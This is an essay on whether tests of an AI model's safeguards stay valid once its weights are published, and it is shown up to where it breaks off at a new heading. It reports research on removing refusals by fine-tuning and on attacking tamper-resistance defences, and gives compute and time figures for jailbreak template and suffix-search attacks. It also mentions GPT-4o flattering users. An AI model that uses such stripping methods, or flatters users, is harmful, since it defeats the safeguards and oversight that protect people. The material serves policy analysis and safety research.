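# Whether the verification of an AI model survives the release of its weights

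## What is verified about an AI model, and what release changes

Verification of an AI model means that one party checks another's claim about the model instead of trusting it. The claim may concern what the model can do, which requests it refuses, or how its developer trained it. The party that checks may be a regulator, a customer or a foreign government. Policymakers began to pay close attention to verification around 2023, when they started to discuss rules for the most capable models and needed a way to know whether companies and rival states were following them. Releasing a model's weights complicates verification because anyone who has a copy can alter it, and an altered copy may behave quite differently from the one the testers examined. There is still disagreement about how much the original test result is worth after release.

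### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A modern AI model is stored as a file of numbers. The numbers describe a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each number, or weight, sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Anyone with the finished file can run the model and keep adjusting its weights.

Producing a model's weights takes far more computing than copying them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives figures for two models that the company published in August 2025 for anyone to download. The larger has about 117 billion weights, and training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips. The resulting file is 60.8 gibibytes and fits in the memory of a single such chip.

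Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The second stage relies heavily on fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an already trained model with comparatively little data and computing power. Fine-tuning turns the model into a usable assistant and adds the chief safeguard, which is refusing dangerous requests. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it does so consistently.

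Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Because refusal training comes after pre-training, it mainly changes how the model responds to a dangerous question and leaves in place most of what the model would need to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 2023 passage in which Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that have hardly changed.

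In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on a set of long-form biology questions. The model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. They then trained a version with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on a general science test held up. A further version, also trained on biology and web browsing, passed the human expert baseline on the same biology questions. The original zero therefore reflected the model's refusals rather than ignorance of biology, although some of the later gain came from the extra biology training and was not knowledge the model already had.

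*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests why refusals are so easy to remove. The researchers collected two models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. Answers to the harmless ones varied widely, and the most common opening words appeared in about 1% of them. Half of one model's answers to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". In a second experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as it learned a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, within roughly 100 training steps. On this account, a refusal is a stock phrase attached to a trigger. The model learns it easily, and someone fine-tuning the model can overwrite it easily, even without meaning harm. The researchers devised more varied refusals that explain what is wrong with each request. These lasted better, but in one model the share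 of harmful answers still rose from about 11% to 70% after further fine-tuning. The models studied were small, with seven or eight billion weights, and larger ones may differ in degree.

Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. A test of such a model shows whether it has the dangerous knowledge, rather than whether it refuses to share it.

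### One side proves, the other checks

Suppose two states agree to test whether their most capable models can help with biological weapons before deploying them widely. Each wants evidence that the other has done so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for these roles. The prover is the side that must show it has complied, and the verifier is the side that checks. Each state is the prover for its own models and the verifier for the other's.

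The prover first fixes which weights the test covers by computing their cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the whole file. Changing even one of 117 billion weights changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The verifier can record the hash without seeing the weights, which are among the prover's most valuable secrets. The exact set of weights that the hash identifies is called the snapshot.

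The verifier then tests the model. The prover wants to keep its weights secret, and the verifier wants to keep its questions secret, since a prover who knew them could train the model to pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip hashes the weights and the code it is running, then signs the hash with its own private key. When the prover later puts the model into service, the chips that run it produce a signed hash in the same way, and the verifier compares the two hashes.

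Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory but not ready for use. When they wrote, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state could mount. The UK AI Security Institute has since tried the approach in a small pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

Some verifiers will have no access to the chips and will see only the answers returned over a network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. The company running the model commits to a record of its computation that it cannot later change without detection, and then must reveal a few entries along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. These spot checks give a weaker guarantee than a full cryptographic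 proof, but they cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

A match between the two hashes establishes that this copy is, number for number, the one the testers examined. It doesn't show anything about other copies or modified versions of the model. A mismatch shows only that the files differ. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer changes the hash, and so does stripping out its refusals. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails, which are tamper-resistant logs of every change, to settle whether one model is a lightly edited descendant of another. Such a log depends on the people who make the changes keeping it.

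The proposals also apply only above a minimum scale of computing. Baker and colleagues consider computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, partly because checks on anything smaller would intrude on ordinary users. They say their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing. Fine-tuning usually takes a similarly small amount, so these methods may not detect it.

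### An expiry date or a seal

The shelf life of a test result is how long people should rely on it. Everyday examples show two ways it can end. A vehicle inspection certificate expires on a set date because brakes and tyres wear gradually and unobserved, and a year is a fair guess at how long they will stay safe. The seal on a jar of tablets gives assurance until someone breaks it, which could happen in three years or this afternoon.

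A weights file with the same hash will behave in ten years as it does now, given the same software and inputs, so the seal is the better comparison. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) tie re-testing to events in this way. They ask developers to test again whenever something material changes, such as the training data, the tools the model can use or the mode of release, rather than rely on earlier assessments. By that rule, a decision to publish the weights of a model that has run only on its developer's computers is itself a reason for a new test.

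There is still a case for putting a date on a model's certificate. Baker and colleagues have the verifier check the prover's declarations periodically, at a chosen frequency, alongside hardware that reveals tampering. A test result can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because testing methods improve. Scher and Thiergart list undiscovered techniques for drawing out a model's abilities among the reasons a test may understate them. But the date would show the age of the test, and the passage of time does not itself make a model's safeguards fail.

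A seal is useful only if it covers everything people will use and any break in it is visible. A developer or a state can meet both conditions as long as it has custody of the weights, meaning it controls every copy, so that none can be copied or changed unnoticed.

### What release changes

Releasing a model means publishing its weights for anyone to download, which removes both conditions. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at more than three million a month. Each download is a separate copy on a separate machine, which its owner can keep, share or edit.

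Developers cannot enforce some safeguards once they release a model's weights. Companies that run a model on their own computers usually add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but a user who runs the model at home can switch them off. If the original test covered the model and its filters together, the result applies to a combination that the user is free to change. The safeguards trained into the weights remain, but users can make them fail by tampering, which means changing the weights or the model's internal workings, and this produces a stripped copy.

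Nobody can see when the verification stops holding for a copy of a released model. A company that hosts its model can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the weights are released, as Tse and colleagues observe, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. The verifier's records won't show how many copies are affected, if any.

No one can undo a release, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss, and it acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety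 Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere stay in use.

Release makes one part of verification easier. Outsiders can download the weights, compute the hash and repeat the developer's tests, without protected chips or spot checks. But once the weights are released, the snapshot they are checking no longer represents all the copies in use. How much this matters depends partly on what the testers recorded. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download, had commonly reported how often the model refuses unsafe requests, which describes only the released version. A worst-case evaluation, in which skilled testers first remove the safeguards and train the model for harm, would provide more information about the altered copies, but *The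 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such analysis as uncommon.

People disagree about when a verification result stops justifying confidence in the model people are actually running. One view is that assurance ends at release because anyone can then remove the safeguards that the testers examined, so a shelf life in months is meaningless and only custody of the weights matters. Another is that removing safeguards still takes some money, time and skill, which deters people who would use a stripped copy only if it required little of each. A third is that it depends on what the testers verified, since a finding about refusals may fail with the first altered copy, while a finding about the worst the model can do may still hold after many alterations.

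## The case that assurance ends when the weights are released

People who think assurance ends at release usually talk about losing control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers "lose control" once a model's weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, reports a fear among opponents of open release that a model's safeguards "evaporate once the weights are public". None of these remarks is about test certificates or how long one should last. It takes an argument to get from them to a claim about shelf life, and the argument has four premises:

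1. A test result describes one snapshot, the exact weights that the testers examined.
2. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can change it without the verifier seeing.
3. Removing the safeguards takes less time than any feasible interval between inspections.
4. A shelf life is informative only if the model changes slowly compared with that interval.

If all four premises are true, a model's test result stops justifying confidence in the model people are running as soon as the weights are released. Holders of the view also conclude that assurance depends only on custody of the weights, but that conclusion requires more than these four premises.

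### From a test result to a shelf life

A verification result describes one snapshot of a model. It remains true of that snapshot after release, but the regulator wants to know about the models people have since made from it. Some findings may carry over to these altered copies, although a measured refusal rate does not.

People can change their copies of a released model unseen, because nobody monitors those copies. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, before they reach the person who uses them. Even that person sometimes doesn't know what has changed. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and they warn that standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage. Even if everyone who had downloaded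 a model answered a survey honestly, the survey would therefore miss some of the altered copies.

The fullest treatment of the problem is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It distinguishes two things a verifier might want to establish, either that all fine-tuning on particular computers follows the agreed rules or that nobody ever modifies a particular model in a way that breaks them. Deciding how long a released model's verification stays valid requires the second kind of assurance, because it covers the model wherever it goes. Small changes take relatively little computing power, they write, which makes fine-tuning "nearly impossible to fully govern if model weights are spread widely". Checking that nobody has altered a given model in a forbidden way "probably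 requires verifiable control of trained models".

Their reasoning about models in use explains why. To prove that people are following a rule, a verifier needs a credible limit on what it has to examine. If a model exists only in twelve data centres, inspectors can visit all twelve. If anyone may hold a copy, a verifier can prove that a stripped copy exists by finding one, but it can never prove that none exists.

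The words "nearly", "fully" and "probably" make this position more cautious than the view it supports, and Harack and colleagues immediately add that governing some of the hardware might still be useful. Their doubts about widely spread weights are harder to dismiss because they think verification could work in data centres. They deliberately assume difficult technical and political conditions, and still conclude that states could verify rules on AI development there within a few years if they made a serious effort.

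Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that company staff and outside testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours over several weeks trying to break the model's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's weights. Inspectors could hardly repeat testing on that scale every few days. Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, describe altering an open-weight model's behaviour as requiring minimal cost and effort.

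Repeating the test on a released model would achieve little, because the published file has not changed. To learn about the copies in use, inspectors would have to examine those copies, but nobody has a list of them, and most are never inspected.

The remaining premise rests on the difference between brakes, which wear gradually, and a seal, which someone can break at any time. If stripping a model takes an afternoon and could happen on any afternoon, a reader learns no more about the model's present state from a certificate with eleven months left than from one with a single month left.

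This part of the argument would fail if removal became slow. Developers might find a way to make fine-tuning a model require about as much computing as training it from scratch, a possibility Harack and colleagues discuss. A certificate could then remain valid for the shortest time in which anyone could do that fine-tuning, and a regulator could print this period on it. The period would start on the date of release, and no later inspection of the published file could renew it.

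### One move against many

The premise that removal is quick looks like the most fragile of the four, because it describes today's defences and somebody may build better ones. But the "structural asymmetry" that Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Few Steps Further* is a reason to expect it to stay true. The defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every later update to the weights, including how long to keep training.

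Zloczower and colleagues argue that training a defence for longer does not help much, because the defender has to commit to it before the attacker decides how long to train. The attacker can study the released weights before choosing. If a developer builds a defence to withstand 1,000 steps of hostile training, the attacker can run 3,000, and if the developer prepares for 3,000, the attacker can run more. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 observation by Carlini and colleagues, about attacks on machine-learning systems generally, that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A durable defence therefore has to withstand more training than its designers used to build or test it.

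Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen recent defences and found that each relied on a limited model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack. They then attacked six of them. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. That exception shows that the attacker's advantage of moving second doesn't guarantee success by itself. Some of the attacks also damaged the model's general abilities, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

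Casper and colleagues take a middle position. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so tamper resistance can at most make this laborious. If they are right, no defence will last indefinitely, but one might still last long enough to be useful.

Release does give the attacker two advantages that the burglar lacks. First, he can fail as often as he likes without anyone seeing. If he ruins a copy, he can delete it and start again from the original file. Second, the defence is fixed at release, while methods of attack improve. Someone who discovers a technique in 2028 can try it on weights published in 2026, whereas the developer of a hosted model can respond by changing the model.

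### How soon, and for which copy

An example with hypothetical figures gives a sense of how fast a verification result lapses on these premises. Suppose that people hold 100,000 copies of a released model, and that each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of losing its safeguards to tampering.

If each copy has a daily chance h of not staying intact, it stays intact for t days with probability (1 − h)^t, which is very close to exp(−ht) when h is small. The probability that all N copies stay intact is this value raised to the power N, or exp(−Nht).

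Here Nh is 10, so people strip the safeguards from about ten copies a day. The chance that every copy is still intact falls to one half when t is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by Nh, which is 0.0693 days, or about 100 minutes. For a single copy, the same calculation gives 6,931 days, or about 19 years. After a full year, exp(−ht) is still 0.964, so about 96% of the 100,000 copies still have their safeguards.

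| Time since release | Chance of at least one stripped copy | Chance that a given copy has lost its safeguards | Expected number of stripped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 50% | 0.0007% | 0.7 |
| 1 day | 99.995% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1 year | practically 100% | 3.6% | about 3,600 |
| 19 years | practically 100% | 50% | about 50,000 |

The columns answer different questions, and people who argue about whether a result "still holds" after release often have different ones in mind.

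The chance that nobody has stripped any copy is exp(−Nht), which falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. This is the right measure for a government that fears what one capable group could do with a single stripped copy, such as make a biological weapon, even if the other 99,999 copies still refuse.

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would ask whether anyone has stripped its particular copy. The chance that nobody has is exp(−ht), however many other copies exist. The hospital doesn't need this formula, because it can check its file against the hash on the certificate.

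The expected share of copies that people have stripped is 1 − exp(−ht). This formula resembles the one for a single copy but describes the whole population, and it matters to an official who wants to know what most users will encounter.

The argument that a result lapses at once applies to the question of whether any copy has been stripped, and it is slightly exaggerated even there. If a regulator wanted to be 95% sure that no stripped copy existed, the certificate in this example would stay valid for about seven minutes after release, which is far too short to be usable. By the same standard, a certificate for a single copy that nobody could duplicate would last about 17 months.

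That answer holds even if the made-up numbers are far off. If the daily chance were one in a million, a hundred times smaller, there would be even odds of a first stripped copy within a week. The chance would have to fall to one in a hundred million for the wait to approach two years. Popular models also have far more than 100,000 copies. With three million copies, roughly gpt-oss-120b's monthly downloads, and the original daily chance, the wait would be a little over three minutes.

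The assumption of independence matters more, and it can make the estimates wrong in either direction. If nobody can strip a model until someone invents a new technique, all 100,000 copies depend on that one event, and 100 minutes is much too short an estimate. But once someone posts a stripped copy, other people can download it without tampering themselves, so the share of stripped copies may rise much faster than the formula predicts. A constant daily chance is also a simplification, since the people most eager to remove a model's safeguards probably start on the first day.

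When only a small share of copies are stripped of their safeguards, a developer has a reason to include safeguards even though some people will remove them. An article at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology policy, argues that the US government should review open-weight models as well as closed ones, and that safeguards are worth having even if they can be removed. In the illustration, the safeguards fail in at least one copy within two hours but still work in 96,000 copies a year later.

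### Recall, and the step to custody

The second conclusion, that assurance depends only on custody, is appealing largely because developers have sometimes taken models back. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 but could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and continued to offer trusted organisations a version without the safeguards, called Mythos. After receiving a US government directive under export control law on June 12, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

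Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The company described this as recalling a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

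One letter was enough because the customers had never held the weights. Another Tech Policy Press article, on the easing of the restrictions, notes that the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic typically run on servers inside the United States. Users abroad can use the models, but the weights stay on those servers. The article adds that open-weight models had so far not been subject to the licensing rules for exporting weights, because nobody can practically contain them after publication. The law firm Paul Weiss, commenting on the same events, warned that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models.

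The same letter about gpt-oss-120b would not have reached the people who had already downloaded the model. AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted in the article on government reviews, says that published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that an American ban would therefore stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

The contrast supports the claim that losing custody means losing the power to withdraw a model, but it doesn't establish that assurance depends *only* on custody. The four premises show at most that a result about safeguards stops applying when custody ends. The stronger conclusion also requires assuming that nothing apart from custody limits what people can do with a model, and that the custodian makes no harmful changes itself.

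The assumption that nothing else limits use is false if taken literally. Harack and colleagues describe how regulated data centres could identify each model by a fingerprint and refuse to run any they don't recognise. Someone with a copy stripped of its safeguards would then have to find computers outside the scheme. They also suggest that tight control of data about biological or chemical weapons could make it harder to train a widely available model to help build them. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right "chokepoints".

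These limits are partial, as some of their proponents acknowledge. Harack and colleagues say that a fingerprint scheme would prove nothing about computers outside it. They doubt that governments could enforce strict rules against unknown models when so many people already use open ones, and they expect it to be very difficult to change what data is available in public and on the dark web. A rule for data centres would also do little about a model like gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single high-end chip, although it might restrict a model that needs hundreds of them. None of these measures makes the original test result valid again. They reduce the danger by making a stripped copy less useful to its holder, but they give the verifier no new information about which copies are intact.

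The assumption about the custodian fails in the GPT-4o case. OpenAI had custody of that model throughout, and the harmful change was its own update. Casper and colleagues note that outside evaluation identified the problem after the new version was in service. A custodian can also let other people change the model. Some developers sell customers the ability to fine-tune a hosted model, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers used such services to bring out harmful behaviour. A verifier who knows only that the weights stayed in the developer's custody cannot rule out either problem.

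The June 2026 recall raises a further difficulty, because nobody had altered the weights. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, and disputed how serious it was. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and the company said other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly, but that somebody probably would in time. The government still lost confidence in the model three days after its release. Anthropic's intact custody of the weights had not kept the earlier test results persuasive, but it did allow the company to withdraw the model the same day.

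## The case that the cost of modification still matters

Security engineers seldom consider a barrier worthless just because somebody can get past it, but people who argue that assurance ends at release apply that standard to a model's safeguards. Safe makers, for example, sell safes with a rating in minutes, and a common grade means that skilled testers with power tools failed to get in within fifteen minutes of work. Buyers know that an expert with enough time will open the door, but they still pay for the safe because most thieves are not experts and few have the time.

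Defenders of safeguards on open-weight models argue that a test result about refusals keeps some of its value after release, as long as removing the refusals takes more effort or money than most people will spend. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model that answered every request, and 900 of them give up when they find they must first learn to fine-tune it. The safeguard has still stopped most of them, even though it failed against the other 100.

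The comparison with a safe makes the model seem more secure than it is in one respect. A safe that takes fifteen minutes to break into protects a shopkeeper partly because an alarm may bring the police in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who is working on downloaded weights at home, so the cost of modification alone has to deter him.

### Work factor

A system's work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of tries. They argue that defenders can learn from this whether breaking the model is possible, but not whether it is feasible on a realistic budget. They think defenders should aim to make attacks take enough effort to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

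The researchers measured an attack's cost as the total number of arithmetic operations in all the model runs it needs, including runs of any helper model. Running a model over a text takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of weights and L is the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). For each attack, they recorded how much computing it had used on average by the time it succeeded on half of a standard set of harmful requests.

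All the attacks changed the wording of the request and left the model's weights unchanged. One wraps the request in a ready-made template, such as a role-play. Another uses the weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The search attack took 20 trillion operations on a version of one model with half a billion weights and 400 trillion on a version with seven billion. The template attack's computation rose less than threefold, from about 8 to 23 trillion operations, and it still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries. Since attackers can choose their method, the template attack's figure is the better guide to the larger model's work factor. In one safety-trained model, the computation needed also varied about fivefold with the kind of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes.

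These attacks take very little time. The search attack took between three and ten hours on a single chip for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each, and the template attack took under twenty seconds. Ehghaghi and colleagues show how to compare models by the effort needed to break them, but they did not test whether any of these attacks takes enough effort to deter anyone.

### Making harmful changes expensive

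In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) had already applied the same thinking to changes in the weights. They assumed that weights would eventually reach everybody, through publication or leaks, and wanted to increase the data, computing and skill needed to adapt a model to a harmful task until an adversary would rather start from scratch.

That aim also limits what a defence can achieve. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. No defence could make misuse of those models cost much more than that, because anyone with the money and expertise could train an equivalent without safeguards.

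Henderson and colleagues simulate the attack during training. They repeatedly fine-tune a copy of the model for the harmful task. After each attempt, they adjust the original weights so that the fine-tuning would have worked less well, while keeping the model good at a permitted task. They tested this on a very small language model with a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify each person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify the person's gender after the researchers had replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their".

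They then gave an attacker 50 attempts to find the best settings for fine-tuning. At every amount of data they tested, the protected model was hardly more useful to him for the blocked task than a network with random weights. An older technique that didn't rehearse the fine-tuning gave no noticeable protection. The protection from rehearsals of just 16 steps held up against attackers who trained for as many as 1,000. Defences for larger models did worse when Zloczower and colleagues later attacked them.

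The demonstration still covered only one narrow task, which the developer had to know in advance. The researchers measured how much data modification required, but left the amount of computing for later work. They warned against overconfidence and expected adversaries to learn to overcome some of the techniques. An attacker could, for instance, reset part of the network and retrain it, but would then lose some of the pre-training that made the model worth downloading.

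Casper and colleagues similarly want defences to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Tse and colleagues extend this reasoning to the removable filters that some developers publish alongside their weights. They recommend these filters partly to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. They also point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk at the frontier.

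### What a stripped copy adds

How onerous is sufficient depends partly on what else a person could use. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, web search and older software. They ask analysts to take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
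2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could also use open models to find flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in doing so. They made this judgement in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. It needs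 to be reassessed for more capable models.

They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

This argument strengthens the case for cost barriers when the alternatives are good. If someone can find everything a stripped copy would give him with a search engine, he has little reason to spend even $50 on the copy, and a weak safeguard will be enough to deter him.

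But the same alternatives limit what the safeguard achieves. If he uses the search engine instead, the safeguard has prevented a modification without preventing any harm. Henderson and colleagues note that restricting access to one model does little if malicious users can turn to an equally capable one that is openly available. A developer that makes its own model's safeguards hard to remove faces the same problem if a rival's are easy to remove.

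Comparing each release with what is already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

### Casual and determined modifiers

A casual modifier would use a stripped copy only if it took little money, time or skill, while a determined modifier will spend a substantial amount of at least one of these. These modifiers differ in degree, and published scales of attacker capacity help quantify the difference.

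The best known comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on how well AI companies could protect their weights from theft. It combines funding, expertise, staff and existing infrastructure into five levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels, which are roughly as follows.

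| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
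| 5. Top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The scale describes thieves, who have to break into a company before they can modify its model's weights. A released model's weights are free, so an attacker can spend the whole budget modifying them.

Even the lowest level describes a casual modifier poorly, since someone who will spend several days and $1,000 on a project is fairly committed to it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts something as an attempt at misuse only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. A novice who makes such an attempt is also more determined than most people who might be curious about a stripped copy. The closest match to a casual modifier is the lowest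 of Tse and colleagues' four groups, ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools and do not modify weights at all.

RAND also cautions against relying too heavily on the estimated price of an attack. A state that already has the tools and trained staff pays much less for one more operation than the full cost of developing the capability. Similarly, a company or research group that fine-tunes models every day may be able to strip a model of its safeguards for little more than the price of the computing, while a beginner would first have to learn how.

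### How many people a given cost stops

A simple model makes the claim about deterrence more precise. Let c be the cost of stripping a model, with time and skill converted into money, and let w be the most a given person will spend. The cost deters everyone whose w is below c. If F(c) is the share of would-be modifiers it deters, then N × (1 − F(c)) out of N go ahead.

Suppose 1,000 people want to modify a model. In this invented example, 900 will spend up to $20, another 90 up to $1,000, and the last ten up to $100,000. If modification costs $5, all 1,000 go ahead. At $500, the first 900 drop out, so F(c) is 0.9 and 100 people remain. At $5,000, another 90 drop out, which leaves ten.

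In this example, the benefit of a better defence depends on whose spending limit the increased cost crosses. Raising the cost from $5 to $21, about fourfold, stops 900 people, while raising it from $5,000 to $95,000, nineteenfold, stops nobody. Real limits would be spread more smoothly, but a regulator would still learn little from a report that a defence makes tampering "ten times harder" without an estimate of what people are willing to spend.

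Clymer and colleagues developed a fuller version for companies that host their models. They measure willingness in time rather than money and calculate expected harm as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how the time that people will invest is distributed, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days. A safeguard reduces p(t) by using up some of the attacker's time. If someone needs 200 answers and can get ten a day from an unprotected model, he will have them in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days in total, he will have them in 60, and a person who is willing to give the project six weeks will run out of patience first.

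The company estimates the extra time by paying skilled testers to get past its safeguards and recording how many harmful requests they fulfil per hour. Experts estimate most of the other quantities, and Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

Release changes this calculation in the attacker's favour. On a hosted model, the effort of evasion tends to grow with the number of requests, because the company can block a successful wording or close an account. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model does that work once and can then ask as many questions as he likes. In the example above, if stripping them took three days, he would have his 200 answers after 23 days rather than 60.

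### When one success is enough

A cost barrier lowers the expected number of modifiers but doesn't guarantee that there will be none. In the earlier illustration with 100,000 copies, the chance that at least one had been stripped reached 50% about 100 minutes after release. If a $5,000 barrier cut the daily chance of tampering a hundredfold, as it cuts the number of modifiers here, reaching 50% would take about a week. That delay is of almost no use to an official who needs every copy to stay intact.

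The value of having fewer people modify a model depends on how harm grows with their number. Fraudulent messages and sexualised images do damage roughly in proportion to how many people make them. If each modifier does equal damage, raising the cost of modification from $5 to $500 prevents 90% of the damage.

With a biological weapon, one success might be a catastrophe, so the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one person succeeds. If n people try independently and each succeeds with probability q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table gives this chance for the 1,000 would-be modifiers under two invented assumptions. In the first, everybody who goes ahead has a 1% chance of success. In the second, each of the ten most willing to spend has a 20% chance, and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

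| Cost of stripping | People who go ahead | Chance of at least one success, equal ability | Chance of at least one success, ability concentrated in the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 90.3% |
| $500 | 100 | 63% | 89.4% |
| $5,000 | 10 | 10% | 89.3% |

The barrier is valuable even against a catastrophe if ability is spread evenly, but if ability is concentrated in the people most willing to pay, deterring the other 990 makes almost no difference. Concentration seems closer to the truth for weapons, since somebody who will spend $100,000 on a model has probably also spent money on equipment and training. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their kind of argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm.

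The figures also hold only if everyone who wants a stripped copy has to make one, which would stop being true as soon as one of the ten posted his for the others to download.

### A price instead of a date

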